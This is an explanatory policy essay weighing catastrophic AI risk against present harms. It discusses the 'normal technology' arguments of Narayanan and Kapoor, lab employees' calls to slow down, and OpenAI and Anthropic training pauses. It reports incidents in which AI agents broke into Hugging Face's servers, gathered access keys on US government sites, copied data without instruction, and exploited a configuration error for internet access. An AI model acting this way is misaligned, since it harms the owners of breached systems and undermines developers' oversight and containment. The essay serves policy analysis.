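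The Paris AI summit in February 2025 provided a rough test, because Brookings noted that policymakers there had moved away from existential risk. If fear of catastrophe had been the main obstacle to work on present harm, that work should have sped up afterward. But in May 2026 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were still complaining that the US federal government had taken no concrete action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides support. They blame slow procedures and the many officials who can block a decision. This evidence comes from one country and two observers working together, but it suggests that paying less attention to catastrophe doesn't automatically free up effort for other work.

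The complaint that fear of catastrophe crowds out present harm is more convincing when applied to research. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI safety research concentrates on dangerous capabilities and that researchers know strikingly little about how criminals use AI. Anthropic's reports on misuse have since filled part of this gap, although a company can report only on its own customers.

### The case for resilience

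In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make one of the most developed arguments for prioritising everyday harm. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, whose effects arrive slowly because organisations take time to adapt.

They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the question. They compare it to the risk from an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also reject expert probabilities as a basis for AI policy, because there are no similar past events to calculate them from. That objection also applies to the 272 experts' estimates.

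They expect adoption to weed out dangerous systems. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for this argument, because the agents took access to another company's servers without anyone having decided to trust them with it.

The attack fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice on defence much better. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, so they would put most protection where attacks arrive, in email filters, software patches and checks on orders for dangerous materials. They call this resilience. The alternative is nonproliferation, which limits who can have powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. In the July attack, OpenAI's containment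 failed, and Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intruders.

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts their account of AI's slow effect on jobs but not their view of its dangers. He thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because its risky abilities can surprise even its developers, and that this might justify extraordinary government action such as blocking a product.

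Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also for the Knight Institute. They acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI, and that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at risk. They object to nonproliferation on practical grounds. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions would therefore delay the spread of AI by a few months, and governments would need ever stricter controls to delay it longer.

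That argument is strong for criminals and terrorists, but it matters less for agents that escape inside the company that built them, because limiting that company's training or testing can work even if rivals have similar models. The AI Futures Project also disputes the pair's premise that strict "speed limits" hold back AI progress. If AI automates research, a lead of a few months could become more valuable.

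*AI Is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the policy conclusions of *AI as Normal Technology* may be correct for the opposite reason. If AI is unusually powerful, it would be dangerous for defenders to slow down while attackers speed up. People can therefore agree on strengthening defences without agreeing on whether AI is a normal technology.

After the summer's incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They offer the essay as a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers, many of whom see the incidents as an alignment crisis that will worsen as agents learn to hide their reasoning.

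### What drove the calls to slow down

In late July 2026, about a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but it did not yet ask for a slowdown.

An early count based on LinkedIn staff numbers found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI division. Signers were a small minority at each company, but they included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both of those companies endorsed the letter.

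Fear of catastrophe was clearly the main motive. The letter warns that automated research could accelerate AI "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". But it also asks for time to address "emerging risks". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, thinks this phrase is meant to be read two ways. He suspects that ordinary readers will think of models breaking into other companies, while many signers mean the end of humanity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agrees that the vagueness is deliberate and defends it as the way to get so many people to sign.

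Mowshowitz also writes that before the attack he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, but afterwards he thought OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix severe problems. The attack did limited damage but made him more worried about a catastrophe, so attention to actual harm can also increase concern about extreme risks.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no laboratory felt able to slow down alone, because its competitors would keep going. OpenAI nevertheless paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the Hugging Face attack, which had already done harm, and early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level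 of hacking ability on the company's own scale, which would threaten much worse harm.

Anthropic said in August that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by 2 September the company had revealed that it too had temporarily stopped some advanced training. These pauses were partial and temporary, so they don't show that a company would give up its lead for long.

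Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) suggests that their leaders' calls for a slowdown may be self-serving, although it also warns against dismissing the danger. OpenAI's response seems too disruptive to be only publicity. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold and estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Staff must now pause any activity that sets off a top-priority alarm unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

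OpenAI announced a second pause in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents found keys for accessing Department of Education data but gathered only public information. Others copied public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* attributes the pause more directly to a research model that had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, less than a week after the announcement, with internet access barred.

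The incidents disclosed in September caused little known damage. OpenAI evidently stopped because of what the same behaviour could do in a stronger model, but isolation and monitoring also protect outsiders from its current agents. The company told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which should help them check their systems. But these measures do little for people who lose money to AI-assisted scams.

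Fear of catastrophe had less influence on the White House. President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information about AI dangers, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### Measures for one worry or both

Several measures help against both worries, while others mainly help against one.

| Measure | Effect on accidents, crime and other scaled harm | Effect on catastrophe |
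|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Stop an agent from deleting live data and its backups | Make it harder for agents to gain a foothold inside a company |
| Incident reporting | Warns other companies about a fault or attack | Gives early evidence that agents are evading control |
| Outside investigation | Finds out which safeguard failed | Shows what agents wanted and whether they deceived people |
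| Stronger cyber defence | Reduces theft and extortion | Protects power, water and model weights |
| Limits on training | Little, since existing models already do the damage | Give researchers time before stronger models arrive |
| Biosecurity, such as screening DNA orders | Little | Blocks a step that an attacker needs, with or without AI |
| Compensation | Repays victims and makes carelessness expensive | Little, because a company can't pay more than it has |
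| Rollback (undoing an agent's actions) | Turns a lost database into a short interruption | Limits some financial disasters but can't undo deaths |
| Consumer rules | Punish false safety claims and unfair practices | Little, unless they also expose poor testing |

The first four rows deserve priority from almost anyone, whatever probability they give to a takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that incident reporting, early warning and better defences will help regardless of AI's future. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites the May 2026 attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software, as a case of underreporting. A prompt report would have helped other software services protect themselves and given officials evidence of a control problem two months before the Hugging Face attack. Officials would still have had to act on that evidence, and OpenAI failed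 to act on its own warnings.

Even these measures take money and staff, but much of that would otherwise have gone to product development. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, uses computing power that the company could have used to train or sell models. A public agency with a fixed budget faces a more direct tradeoff between catastrophic risk and present harm, because any investigator it assigns to an AI laboratory can't work on consumer fraud.

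Preventing catastrophe and reducing present harm conflict most sharply over open-weight models. Hugging Face needed one to analyse the July attack, so a ban on such models would have left it worse prepared for the kind of harm that was already happening. But an open-weight model that gave serious help with a biological weapon would remain available indefinitely.

Concentrating AI in a few companies presents a similar problem. Governments can watch three developers more easily than 300, but then more agents share each flaw. If every agent ran the same model, one fault could cost $50 billion. If agents were split evenly among five models with unrelated faults, one fault would cost $10 billion. If each of the five failed as often as the single model did, failures would be five times as common and the average loss over time would be the same, but each disaster would be much smaller.

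Limits on training can also hurt defenders, who would wait longer for models that find flaws in their software. Giving them early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, only partly solves this, because the developer has to choose who gets access. The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. If open models catch up in six months, a hospital can gain a great deal by fixing its systems in that time, but almost nothing if it has nobody to install the patches. A government that restricts powerful models would therefore still need to pay for some of the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.
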